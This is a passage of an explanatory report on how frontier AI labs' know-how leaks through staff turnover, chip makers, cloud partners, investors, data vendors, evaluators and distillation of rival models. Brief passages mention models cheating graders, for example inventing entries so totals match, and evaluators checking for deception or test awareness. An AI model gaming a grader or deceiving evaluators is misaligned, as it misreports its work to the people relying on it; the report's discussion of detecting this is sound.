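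Top researchers told Axios that, besides pay, they care about access to compute, influence over what a lab builds and freedom to pursue their own approach. Amodei refused to match Meta's offers because he thought it would be unfair to equally talented staff whom Meta had not approached. Anthropic still had the best retention in SignalFire's 2025 data. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. These figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, so they mostly describe the period before Meta's hiring drive. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cautions that young, small companies are hard to compare with older ones.

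Even the highest of these retention rates is too low to keep a widely shared secret. If 30 people know the details of a breakthrough and each has an 80% chance of staying for two years, six will leave on average, and the chance that all 30 stay is about 0.1% (0.8<sup>30</sup>). The actual risk of a leak is lower, because some of those who leave won't join rivals and a lab can pay extra to the few who know most. Still, good retention will usually only delay a method's spread.

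Other forms of secrecy can make retention harder. DeepMind's hiring advantage shrank as it tightened its rules on publishing, and Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Fortune that research-minded staff had become more interested in leaving. DeepMind also shifted towards commercial products at the same time, so the publishing rules may not be the main cause. Still, if a lab stops its researchers from publishing, some may move to a competitor and take their knowledge of the unpublished work with them.

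Another drawback of using very strict retention terms to keep know-how inside a lab is that they would discourage researchers from resigning in protest. Resigning is one of the few ways researchers can put pressure on a lab they believe is taking dangerous risks. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future superhuman systems, left for Anthropic in 2024 and said publicly that safety at OpenAI had not kept pace with its products. If leaving had meant forfeiting everything he had earned, he might have stayed and kept quiet.

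## Chip makers, cloud providers and investors

Frontier labs have to share know-how with companies they don't control. Most labs train their models on another company's chips, often in another company's data centres, and raise money from investors who may also back a rival. These partners learn some things because their work requires it, and others only because a contract entitles them to the information.

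A lab that wants a chip maker to tune software for its model has to disclose some of the model's design. A model spends most of its running time multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices, and engineers write a small program called a kernel to speed up each type of multiplication. To write a good kernel, the chip maker's engineer has to know how large the matrices are, how precisely the chip must store each number, and how often the chips exchange results. The sizes show how wide the model's layers are and, in a mixture of experts, how big each expert is. The engineer learns nothing from them about the training data or how the lab scores answers in reinforcement learning. The lab can also keep its weights private, because a model filled with random numbers runs at roughly the same speed as a trained one.

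A cloud provider, which rents out computers in its data centres, can estimate how much compute a customer's training run used:

$$\text{compute} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{share of peak achieved} \times \text{time}$$

A cloud provider can estimate how much computation a lab used for a training run, because its billing records show the number of chips and the length of the run. Outsiders have to guess both. For example, a lab might rent 20,000 H100s for 90 days. Each chip can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that, for a total of about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. This is somewhat more than Epoch AI's rough estimate for o1. The provider may also notice that a run stopped early, which could mean that an experiment failed.

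| Partner | What it learns by doing its job | What it learns only if the lab agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Matrix sizes, number formats, how chips exchange data | Source code, early copies of a model, plans for future models |
| Cloud provider | Number of chips, timing of runs, use of models sold on its platform | Training methods, research models, the right to use weights |
| Investor | Very little | Accounts, forecasts, board papers, sometimes a licence to the technology |

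### Nvidia's code and engineers

Chip makers gain when more developers can train large models, because each developer is a potential customer. Nvidia released Megatron, its software for training language models on many chips at once, in September 2019. Megatron was important to other developers because OpenAI never released the software it had used to train GPT-3.

OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3, shows why such software is necessary. Its 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, but each of Meta's chips had only 80 gigabytes of memory. Megatron splits a matrix of weights *A* into columns and puts each part on a different chip. With two chips, the input *X* goes to both:

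$$XA = X\,[A_1 \;\; A_2] = [XA_1 \;\; XA_2]$$

Each chip stores half of the weights and does half of the work, and the chips then combine their results. Nvidia later extended the code so that developers could also place different layers on different chips.

Nvidia's Megatron code went into Meta's OPT-175B, AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1-Jumbo, EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM, a model from the research collaboration BigScience. Sid Black, who worked on GPT-NeoX-20B, found the code frustrating to extend but very fast. Even Meta, which had far more engineers than EleutherAI, built on it. Nvidia had started from the published design of GPT-2, so in this case the supplier spread its own engineering skill rather than a customer's secrets.

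A supplier's engineers can also help a developer directly. In a letter to the US commerce secretary, the House Select Committee on China (2026) alleged that Nvidia staff had helped DeepSeek train its V3 model, the base for R1, much more efficiently. The letter quotes Nvidia records that credit an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" and state that V3's full training took only 2.788 million hours of chip time. DeepSeek used H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market and sold there until the United States restricted them in 2023.

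Such help can be very valuable. For example, if tuning raised the share of peak speed that DeepSeek achieved from 30% to 40%, the same training would have taken about 3.7 million hours without the tuning. But the quoted records don't show how much Nvidia contributed. Both phrases also appear in DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3, so Nvidia's staff may have been repeating their customer's account.

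The committee concedes that DeepSeek looked like an ordinary civilian company at the time and that Nvidia gave it standard technical support. Nvidia replied, in The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China’s military*, that China has more than enough domestic chips for its armed forces and that it would be foolish for them to depend on American technology. This answers the letter's complaint about military use but does not explain what Nvidia's engineers taught DeepSeek. The letter does not allege that those engineers passed on methods learned from American labs.

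The committee was still investigating Nvidia's dealings with China in December 2026, when it and another House committee questioned Jensen Huang for nearly 12 hours. According to The Business Times' *US lawmakers say Nvidia’s Jensen Huang was evasive after denying sharing secrets* (2026), lawmakers asked about chips reaching China and his relationship with an alleged Chinese spy. Huang said he did not believe he had given her confidential information.

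### What cloud providers learn

The best evidence on cloud providers comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a competition regulator that can order companies to hand over internal documents. Its 2025 staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion, Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion. All three also build models that may compete with those of their partners.

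More than one of these partnerships gave the cloud provider access to core technology such as models, training methods or source code. Early in one partnership, the provider listed "pretraining algorithmic insights" among the things the companies might share. One provider saw its partnership as a stopgap until its own model could compete. Another document mentions the risk of providers "cloning" their partners' research.

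The documents also show how tacit knowledge could spread. At least one partnership let employees work inside the other company's teams, and one company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for transferring information about technology. A provider wrote that working with a lab would help it learn the "art" of refining models sooner than if it waited for its own models to mature.

Providers also learn from the business relationship itself. One provider said it could see from its partner's needs what AI infrastructure would require several years ahead. Labs also test their partners' chips and suggest improvements, so each lab's experience shapes hardware that the provider can use for its own models. A provider that sells many developers' models through its cloud can see which models customers choose, even when it hasn't invested in the developer.

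At least one cloud provider had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them, which would be distillation with privileged access.

These findings are unusually direct because they come from the companies' own files, but the FTC removed trade secrets and most of the names. Readers often can't tell which company wrote a document, or whether a plan went ahead. The companies supplied their information by September 2024, and their agreements have since changed.

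### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology

Microsoft has the most extensive publicly known rights to another lab's know-how. In 2023 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". Microsoft set out these rights in more detail in October 2025, when it announced a new agreement (Microsoft, 2025), and it announced changes in April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026).

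| Technology | Terms announced in October 2025 | Terms announced in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Licence through 2032; exclusive until artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Licence through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Confidential research methods | Rights through 2030, or until an expert panel verified AGI if that came first | Not mentioned |
| Architecture, weights, code for running and fine-tuning models | Microsoft keeps its rights; these do not count as research | Not mentioned separately |
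| Consumer hardware | Excluded | Not mentioned |

The 2025 agreement's definition of research excludes model architecture, weights and fine-tuning code. Microsoft still keeps its rights to all of these, and the earlier expiry date for research methods does not apply to them.

Microsoft's rights to research methods have been less clear since April 2026. *Openai microsoft renegotiate contract* (2026) reports that the new agreement dropped the expert panel. This removed one of the two events that could have ended those rights. The other, the end of 2030, may still apply, but Microsoft's announcement doesn't confirm this.

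The 2025 terms allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. Its compute would be limited if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone declared AGI. But Microsoft described the limits as much larger than the systems then used to train leading models, so it could still have built a model as large as those.

The research rights covered models that OpenAI meant only for internal use. If OpenAI had built a dangerous model and decided not to release it, Microsoft could still have had rights to the model and the methods behind it, so containing them would have depended partly on Microsoft. The agreement required "appropriate safety guardrails" for models developed after AGI, without publicly specifying them.

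Microsoft has since become a serious developer of its own models. In June 2026 it presented MAI-Thinking-1, claiming that people in blind tests preferred it to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and that it matched Claude Opus 4.6 on coding. Tech Times' *Microsoft Built Its Own AI To Depend On OpenAI And Anthropic Less* (2026) cautioned that the claim still needed neutral replication. In July, Microsoft was using its own models for some features that had relied on OpenAI or Anthropic, as Stan (2026) reports in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*. By October its AI chief was telling staff that Microsoft had built a better model than OpenAI's with a quarter of the compute, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s*.

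If the two models were the same age, Microsoft got at least four times as much out of each unit of compute. But at the rate in the RAND study, the field becomes four times as efficient in about 16 months, so Microsoft's result would be much less impressive if OpenAI's model was a year older.

It is unclear how much OpenAI's work contributed to these models. Microsoft had the right to use many of OpenAI's methods, but it also had its own researchers and enormous computing resources. Its progress is what one would expect if it had learned a great deal from OpenAI, but doesn't prove that it did.

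### What investors learn

Investors usually learn about a lab's business rather than its methods. A board member votes on major decisions and sees the papers prepared for those decisions. A board observer can attend meetings but not vote. An investor with no place on the board can still have information rights, which entitle it by contract to particular information, such as accounts or forecasts.

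Investors can know a lot about a lab's plans even when they have little formal control over it. Amazon and Google reportedly hold non-voting shares in Anthropic. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024, but a spokesperson said it would continue to receive information. The FTC found that at least one partnership explicitly required the lab to share financial and performance data, and at least one gave the investor advance notice of important decisions.

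Such plans can contain technical clues. If a board paper includes a request for a huge budget for one research direction, that is a strong hint, though not proof, that the direction works.

The risk is greater when the same person or company is involved with competing labs. Reid Hoffman sat on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years, and left OpenAI's board in 2023 to avoid potential conflicts of interest. He had also co-founded Inflection, a rival AI start-up. In messages reproduced in *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised a board member's past help but called his involvement with Inflection "an uncareful decision".

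Altman added that OpenAI now had enough leverage to ask new investors for a "soft promise" not to back competitors, though only a few companies could ever do so. Such a promise costs a lab some potential funding, and it's hard to demand from companies that also supply compute. OpenAI later made a $50 billion deal with Amazon, already one of Anthropic's largest backers. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside backer in the FTC's study, has become a major partner of Anthropic.

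### How much know-how reaches competitors

There is strong public evidence that partners have access to a lab's know-how, but much weaker evidence that this know-how has reached a competitor. The FTC documents show access and, in one case, a plan to train on a partner's outputs. Microsoft's agreements establish legal rights. Nvidia is alleged to have helped a follower, but not to have used another lab's secrets to do so. None of this evidence shows a particular unpublished technique passing from one lab, through a supplier, to a rival.

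Such transfers may be rare because suppliers could lose a lot of business. Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and $3 billion on Google's, and either provider would put that income at risk by passing Anthropic's methods to another customer. Von Hippel's steel engineers kept their trading partners' trust for a similar reason.

But a transfer of this kind would also be hard to detect. The contracts are mostly secret, and an engineer who has solved one customer's problem can't forget the solution when helping the next. The engineer may not even think of the solution as secret, especially if it ends up as a general improvement to the supplier's software. Labelling firms that serve several labs also have trouble keeping what they learn from one customer out of their work for another.

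A supplier's fear of losing customers also gives less protection when the supplier builds its own frontier models, because it can profit from what it learns without telling anyone else, and its contract may permit this. The channel therefore probably most helps companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which already have the compute and staff to use what they learn. Weaker developers gain more from open software such as Megatron and from a chip maker's technical support.

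### Contracts, separate teams and in-house hardware

A contract can limit what information a partner receives, how the partner may use it and for how long. Restricting access works better than restricting use, because a lab can check which files it has shared but can't easily tell whether an idea from one of them influenced a partner's model. Labs that badly need money or compute may have to give partners broad rights anyway. The FTC noted that cloud companies were by far the largest sources of money and compute for the two labs it studied.

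A cloud provider can also keep the engineers who help a lab separate from those who build the provider's own models, and a chip maker can assign different engineers to competing customers. This duplicates work when customers have the same problem. If five labs run into a fault that takes three weeks to fix, five isolated teams will spend 15 weeks of work on it, while a shared team would spend three. Separation also defeats the purpose of a partnership meant to teach the provider how to build models.

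A lab can also refuse to share its models before release. Developers usually give leading chip makers early copies so that the models run well on their chips from the start. DeepSeek did not give Nvidia or AMD an early copy of its V4 model, but gave Huawei and other Chinese chip makers a head start of several weeks, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia, sources say*. Withholding a model can make it run less efficiently at first on the chips most customers use. This drawback is shrinking, since the industry analyst Ben Bajarin estimates that AI coding tools have cut the time needed to tune a model for a chip from months to weeks.

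A lab that used its own chips and data centres would be better protected, but at enormous expense. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Microsoft's cloud, which gives an idea of how much computing it would otherwise have had to provide itself. Changing suppliers is also slow. In July 2019 OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later. Software written for one company's chips often won't run on another's without substantial changes.

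A lab that designs its own chips still has to show the design to whoever manufactures them. The Information has reported that Anthropic and Samsung have held talks about manufacturing a custom AI chip. Designing chips also gives a lab more secrets to guard, as Google found when an engineer took its chip-design files. If a lab trains its models entirely in its own buildings, no outside provider can confirm how much compute it is using, so a government would find it harder to check that the lab had kept a promise to slow down.

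## Data and evaluation firms that serve several labs

Data firms learn what a lab wants its next model to do, whereas a chip maker may learn how the lab built its current one. Data firms recruit people to write and grade answers, and build the tasks that models practise on during reinforcement learning. Evaluation firms test models, often before release. Both often work for competing labs. Mercor, one of the largest data firms, has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as newer labs such as Thinking Machines, according to Weinberg and Hornstein's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*.

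### What data firms make

Labs once needed people mainly to label pictures or rate a chatbot's answers, but they now also want doctors, lawyers and engineers to turn their work into training material. For one recent set of tests, Mercor assembled 256 professionals with nearly 13 years' experience on average. They spent five to ten days building simulated companies with internal files and working software (Dagher, 2026, *America Must Protect Its Training Data*).

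Labs buy environments and tasks, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this industry for Epoch AI's newsletter. An environment is the software in which the model acts, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. A task is an instruction, such as making a table of revenue by region, together with a grader that scores the result. The grader may be a program that compares the table with a correct one, or a second model that follows a rubric, which lists criteria and the points for each. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, and a good copy of a complex product like Slack can cost about $300,000.

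After training on each batch of tasks, a lab finds out what its model still can't do and orders more tasks to fill the gaps. A firm that has served a lab for two years therefore has a record of the weaknesses in that lab's models and of what the lab tried in response.

### What a task brief reveals

Suppose a lab sends a data firm the following invented brief, with a rubric in the last two lines.

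| Line in the brief | What a rival could infer |
|---|---|
| Write 400 tasks on closing a company's monthly accounts | The lab is training for office finance work and may be spending $80,000 to $800,000 on this batch |
| Each task should take an accountant three to six hours | The lab thinks its model can learn from jobs of this length |
| Our model should succeed at least once in 64 attempts, but in no more than 30% of them | The current model usually fails at this work |
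| 15 points for reporting conflicting invoices instead of guessing | The model probably guesses too often |
| No points if the model invents an entry to make the totals match | The model has probably cheated this way before |

The third line might also give away a training setting, because GRPO needs at least one success among a model's attempts to learn from a hard task. If the model succeeds 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

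$$1-(1-0.02)^n$$

If a model solves a task in 2% of attempts, its chance of at least one success is 28% in 16 attempts and 73% in 64, so a lab that accepts very hard tasks probably makes many attempts at each. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. But a rival couldn't be sure that the lab used the same number of attempts in training.

The rule against invented entries may be the most useful line to a rival, because copying it avoids a problem the lab may have found only after a failed training run. Interviewees named cheating the grader as a top concern, and one founder said checking for it takes "many many iterations".

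The brief does not contain the training algorithm, the pretraining data, details of how the lab mixes this batch with others, or evidence of whether the training worked. The data firm may not know these things either, because its customers can use the same task for reinforcement learning, for testing, or to produce worked examples for a model to imitate.

### When a vendor reuses its work

A data firm can sell the same environment to several labs, or use what it learned from one customer to build a better product for another. Barber and Denain report that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one, so a firm that can find six buyers earns more by selling to all of them than by selling exclusively to one.

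Some of those buyers are followers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) summarises two investigations. *Forbes* reported that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data firms, and the newsletter *ChinaTalk* linked nine such firms to work for Chinese labs. Data that *ChinaTalk* reviewed indicated that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that Surge AI sold environments to the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai, and that the environments did a lot to improve two of the labs' models.

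The $500 million estimate is third-hand, from two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, and it covers all kinds of data work. Kulikova (2026), who describes a public quarrel between Mercor and rival data firms, reports that Mercor's chief executive says Chinese customers bring in less than 1% of revenue and denies helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. At Mercor's revenue rate in the first half of 2026, 1% would be about $12 million a year. If his figure and the $500 million estimate are both right, nearly all of that money went to other firms. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and is seeking Chinese developers as customers, so its sales to them may grow.

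By contrast, the researcher Nathan Lambert, who visited most of the leading Chinese labs in spring 2026, found almost no Chinese data industry comparable to the American one. A summary of his account by the blogger bayesiansapien (2026) lists among his main observations that the labs build data in-house instead of buying it. The two accounts are compatible if the labs build what they can and buy the hardest material abroad.

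These reports show, some more firmly than others, that the same firms supply both leaders and followers. They don't show that any firm gave a follower tasks that a frontier lab had commissioned for itself. A firm's general skill probably spreads more easily than the tasks themselves, because its managers can use what they have learned about good tasks when working for other clients, without copying any files.

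### Contractors and staff who work for competitors

The people who write and grade answers are mostly contractors, and many work on several labs' projects. Smith (2025) reports that four contractors who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots told *Business Insider* they saw unredacted personal data more often in that work than on similar projects for other companies. They were talking about privacy, but their account shows that contractors can compare one lab's work with another's.

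A single contractor usually knows little beyond the instructions for one project. But hundreds of contractors may see those instructions, which makes them hard to keep secret. A contractor who describes them from memory may still leave out most of the rubric.

Managers at data firms know far more, because they see many projects and talk to the labs. Mercor has offered staff at its rival micro1 signing bonuses of $500,000 to $2 million, according to Forbes' *The AI Talent Wars Have Hit Data Labeling* (2026).

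A lawsuit shows how a lab's plans could reach a data firm that the lab never hired. In September 2025 Scale AI sued Mercor and Eugene Ling, a former Scale executive who had just joined Mercor, alleging that they stole trade secrets. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) reports that Scale accuses Ling of taking over 100 confidential files, some about Scale's plans for a major customer, and giving them to Mercor. Bloomberg Government's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025) reports that Scale also alleges Ling met Mercor's chief executive while still working at Scale. These are Scale's allegations, and a strategy for winning a customer's business may contain little about how the customer trains its models.

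### When a competitor buys into the vendor

In June 2025 Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new "superintelligence" lab (TechBriefly, 2025). Scale's other customers were now sending their instructions to a firm that a competitor partly owned. Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave, and rival labs worried that Meta could learn about their strategy and technology, according to a Reuters report that Buteau summarises in *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*.

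A customer that leaves protects only its future projects. Wang had probably learned at least roughly what Scale's main customers were ordering, and he took that knowledge to Meta even if Meta never saw a customer's file. Customers that leave also have to send their work to another firm. Dagher cites an industry count in which four American companies hold more than 75% of the market, so two labs that leave the same firm may well end up hiring the same replacement.

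### Open documents and the Mercor breach

Scale had also been careless with its customers' documents. *Business Insider* found 85 of them, totaling thousands of pages, in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. They included at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google's projects, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. Scale then disabled public sharing and began an investigation. Awesome Capital (2025) notes that there was no sign the open files had led to a breach, though a rival might have been able to read them undetected.

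Mercor suffered a more serious failure in March 2026. Attackers published poisoned versions of LiteLLM, free software that connects programs to AI models. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* reports that these versions were online for only about 40 minutes. On 30 March the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have four terabytes of Mercor's data, and Mercor confirmed a breach within days, according to Nolan (2026), *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup*.

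The hackers claimed to have source code and video interviews with experts, and allegedly offered the data for $1 million without exclusive rights. That is less than Mercor pays its contractors in a day, which is more than $1.5 million according to Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*. But Kannegieter says it is unclear how much training data or information about the labs' methods the hackers took. At least seven class actions followed over contractors' personal information, which included biometric data and screenshots, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). Screenshots taken during work could show parts of a lab's instructions.

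Meta paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026). OpenAI investigated whether the hackers had its training data, but kept its projects going. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic also investigated. In July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers. Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70% more than in all of 2025. Most labs apparently thought losing Mercor's work would be worse than risking another breach.

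### Outside evaluators

Evaluators are a separate case because their access is for safety testing. A lab that tests its own model has a commercial reason to play down what it finds. Government institutes, non-profit groups and specialist companies can check the lab's claims before release, usually under confidentiality agreements. Broader access lets them find more, but it also increases the harm a leak could do.

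| Access | What it helps an evaluator find | What a leak could give a rival |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Obvious dangerous abilities | Early proof of what the model can do |
| A version without safeguards | The worst a determined user could achieve | Dangerous answers and a fuller view of its abilities |
| The model's full reasoning | Signs of deception, or of the model noticing a test | Examples for training another model |
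| Details of the training | Whether test questions were in the training data | Parts of the recipe |

A lab can give this access without handing over its weights. The evaluator can send questions to a model on the lab's own servers, and the lab can record every request. The transcripts pose a limited risk because there are few of them. An evaluator that runs 500 tasks ten times each has 5,000 transcripts, under 1% of the roughly 800,000 examples used in one stage of training DeepSeek's R1. They could still help a rival teach a model one narrow skill. In tests of whether a model will help with weapons, the rubric can be more dangerous than the transcripts because it contains correct answers written by experts.

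The confidentiality agreements are mostly private, so outsiders can't judge how well they work. A failure at a shared evaluator can also affect several labs at once. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, links incidents at three labs to one testing firm and treats them as a warning about containment, the barriers that keep a model from reaching outside systems during testing.

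More evaluators would find more dangers but would also increase the risk of a leak. Suppose each team has a 60% chance of finding a particular danger and a 2% chance of leaking something important. Three independent teams would together have a 94% chance of finding the danger and a 6% chance of a leak. With a fourth team, the chances would be 97% and 8%. The benefit of each extra team shrinks quickly, and even faster if the teams use similar tests. But the first few teams are well worth that risk, because a leak from an evaluator usually reveals what a model can do, while a missed danger could reach millions of users.

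### What a rival would gain

Good tasks can improve a model. Mercor reported that training an open-weight Qwen model on 1,928 tasks raised its score on a separate set of 480 tasks from 16% to 27%. A follower that stole the training tasks could try the same training without paying the specialists who wrote them.

A lab that stole the tasks would still have to pay to train on them. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from the start-up Mechanize that this takes about $2,400 in compute per task. If the tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, stealing them saves between 8% and 45% of the combined cost. This understates the time saved, because the industry's main bottleneck is keeping quality high while producing more tasks. *Forbes* reported that ready-made data may also reduce the time Chinese labs spend testing training approaches.

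Weaker followers can also use some of this material. One founder told Barber and Denain that trailing labs tend to prefer worked examples, which they can add to ordinary training without building a large reinforcement-learning system. Expert demonstrations are therefore easier to use than a brief or a grader. A small group would still need someone else's base model.

For catastrophic risk, what the tasks cover matters more than how many there are. *ChinaTalk* warned that environments for cybersecurity or biology could have dangerous uses, but did not establish that the reported sales included any such environments. It also cautioned that training on coding tasks doesn't necessarily make a model good at hacking.

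### What protection costs

A lab can pay a data firm for exclusive rights to the tasks it buys. If 1,000 tasks would cost $1 million on ordinary terms, exclusive rights would raise the price to $4 million or $5 million. The contract can stop the firm from reselling the tasks, but the firm's staff will still remember which kinds of task the lab wanted and which graders failed.

Labs can also do the work themselves, and one founder told Barber and Denain that this has become much more common. Doing so keeps training priorities private and avoids the data firm's profit margin. But it is hard to find, manage and check hundreds of specialists for a project that may last a few weeks, and data firms sell that service.

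Some labs keep the environment to themselves and ask outside firms only for data that fits it, as seanzcai describes in *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*. A lab could also give each firm a different subject, so that none sees the whole plan. But a firm that can't run the lab's model in the real environment will find it harder to notice that the model can cheat, so the lab has to do more of the checking. Splitting a project also gives less protection if the firms recruit the same contractors.

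Dagher argues that the US government should bar sales of custom training data to leading Chinese developers. He thinks such a rule would be easier to enforce than limits on who may use a model, because data firms have only a few customers, all well known. A sales ban would not stop hackers, so Kannegieter wants the government to help data firms with security, as the National Security Agency already does for defence contractors.

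## Training on a rival model's outputs

A follower that wants expert answers to train on can buy them from a data firm or question a rival's model. Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). Labs routinely distil their own models. Google's small, fast Gemini Flash models learned from larger Gemini models, according to *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). Helen Toner leads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board. The dispute is about followers that distil a competitor's model without permission.

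### Two objectives

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. In classical distillation, which Google researchers introduced in 2015, the student learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities. Training lowers this quantity:

$$L_{\text{classical}} = \sum_t \sum_v p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log \frac{p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_S(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

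Here *x* is the prompt, *y<sub><t</sub>* is the answer so far, and *v* runs through every token in the vocabulary. The teacher's probability is *p<sub>T</sub>* and the student's is *p<sub>S</sub>*. The total is zero when the two models give every token the same probability.

A customer who reaches a rival's model over the internet normally gets only text. The follower collects the answers and trains its own model to predict them, as it would with any other text:

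$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The formula contains only *y<sub>t</sub>*, the token the teacher wrote. This is imitation on synthetic data, meaning training text written by a model. The researcher Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "synthetic data" describes today's practice better, though most people call both methods distillation.

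If the teacher gives "however" a 70% chance of coming next, "but" 20% and "yet" 10%, classical distillation teaches the student all three numbers at once. A follower with only the text sees one word, and would need about 100 samples to estimate the 70% to within five points. It therefore needs more of the teacher's answers, but it can still learn a great deal from them, because with enough text both methods pull the student towards the same probabilities.

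*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading labs' industry body, explains that a developer distilling its own model or an openly licensed one can also train the student on the teacher's internal activations. A developer using a rival's model as a customer can't see these activations.

### Capability without the method

A model's answer to a hard problem may show it splitting the problem into parts, checking a result and going back to fix an error. A student model trained on many such answers becomes more likely to do the same on new problems. But the answers reveal little about how the developer produced the teacher model. They don't show the training algorithm, the data mixture or the failed experiments.

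Training on a rival model's answers mainly helps a follower approach that one model, on the kinds of task it asked about, so the follower needs new answers when the model's developer releases a better one. A leaked training method, by contrast, would improve every model the follower builds afterwards.

A follower can also use a rival's model to help with the training method itself, by having it grade answers or do engineering work. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses DeepSeek of using Claude as a reward model for reinforcement learning by having it score answers against rubrics. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) alleges that Alibaba used Claude to help build reinforcement-learning environments and that the Chinese lab Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, used it to write tasks and filter training data. These uses save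 the follower skilled work, though they don't reveal Anthropic's secret training methods.

### How much a student gains

DeepSeek's R1 paper gives the clearest public measurements of the effect of training one model on another's outputs. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's open Qwen models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1, with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

| Model | Weights | 2024 AIME (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
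|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 671 billion | 79.8 | 65.9 |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 16.9 |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7 | 53.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6 | 57.2 |
| Qwen with reinforcement learning only | 32 billion | 47.0 | 40.2 |

The largest distilled model had a twentieth of its teacher's weights but scored within about seven points of it in mathematics. It also scored more than 25 points higher than the same base model trained only with reinforcement learning. The smallest model gained much less, so a student model needs some existing ability to learn from good examples.

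An outsider should expect somewhat smaller gains. DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning and could discard faulty examples, while a rival may see only a summary of the reasoning. A computer can check answers to mathematics and programming problems, which makes it easy to select good examples. The table doesn't show how well distillation works for tasks such as managing a long research project.

The amount of text is small for AI training. If each of the 800,000 examples had 5,000 tokens, they would total 4 billion, or about 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pretrained V3, R1's base model. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, they would cost $40,000. Unless the student's developer starts from someone else's base model, it must also pay to train one, which costs far more.

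Epoch AI roughly estimates that a follower may get close to a leader's model with several times less compute. If the saving is threefold, a follower with 1 unit of compute can match what would otherwise take 3. A leaked method that tripled efficiency would help as much at first, but the gain from distillation shrinks as the follower's model approaches the leader's, and distillation can't begin until the follower has access to the leader's model.

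### Why followers still need reinforcement learning

A student model that has only copied good solutions has had little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. If it has a 1% chance at each step of getting into a situation unlike any in the teacher's answers, its chance of avoiding such situations throughout a 100-step task is only 37% (0.99<sup>100</sup>). In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own attempts, including the ones that go wrong, so it learns from the situations it gets into. Practice at recovering matters most for agents, which may take hundreds of steps to finish a job.

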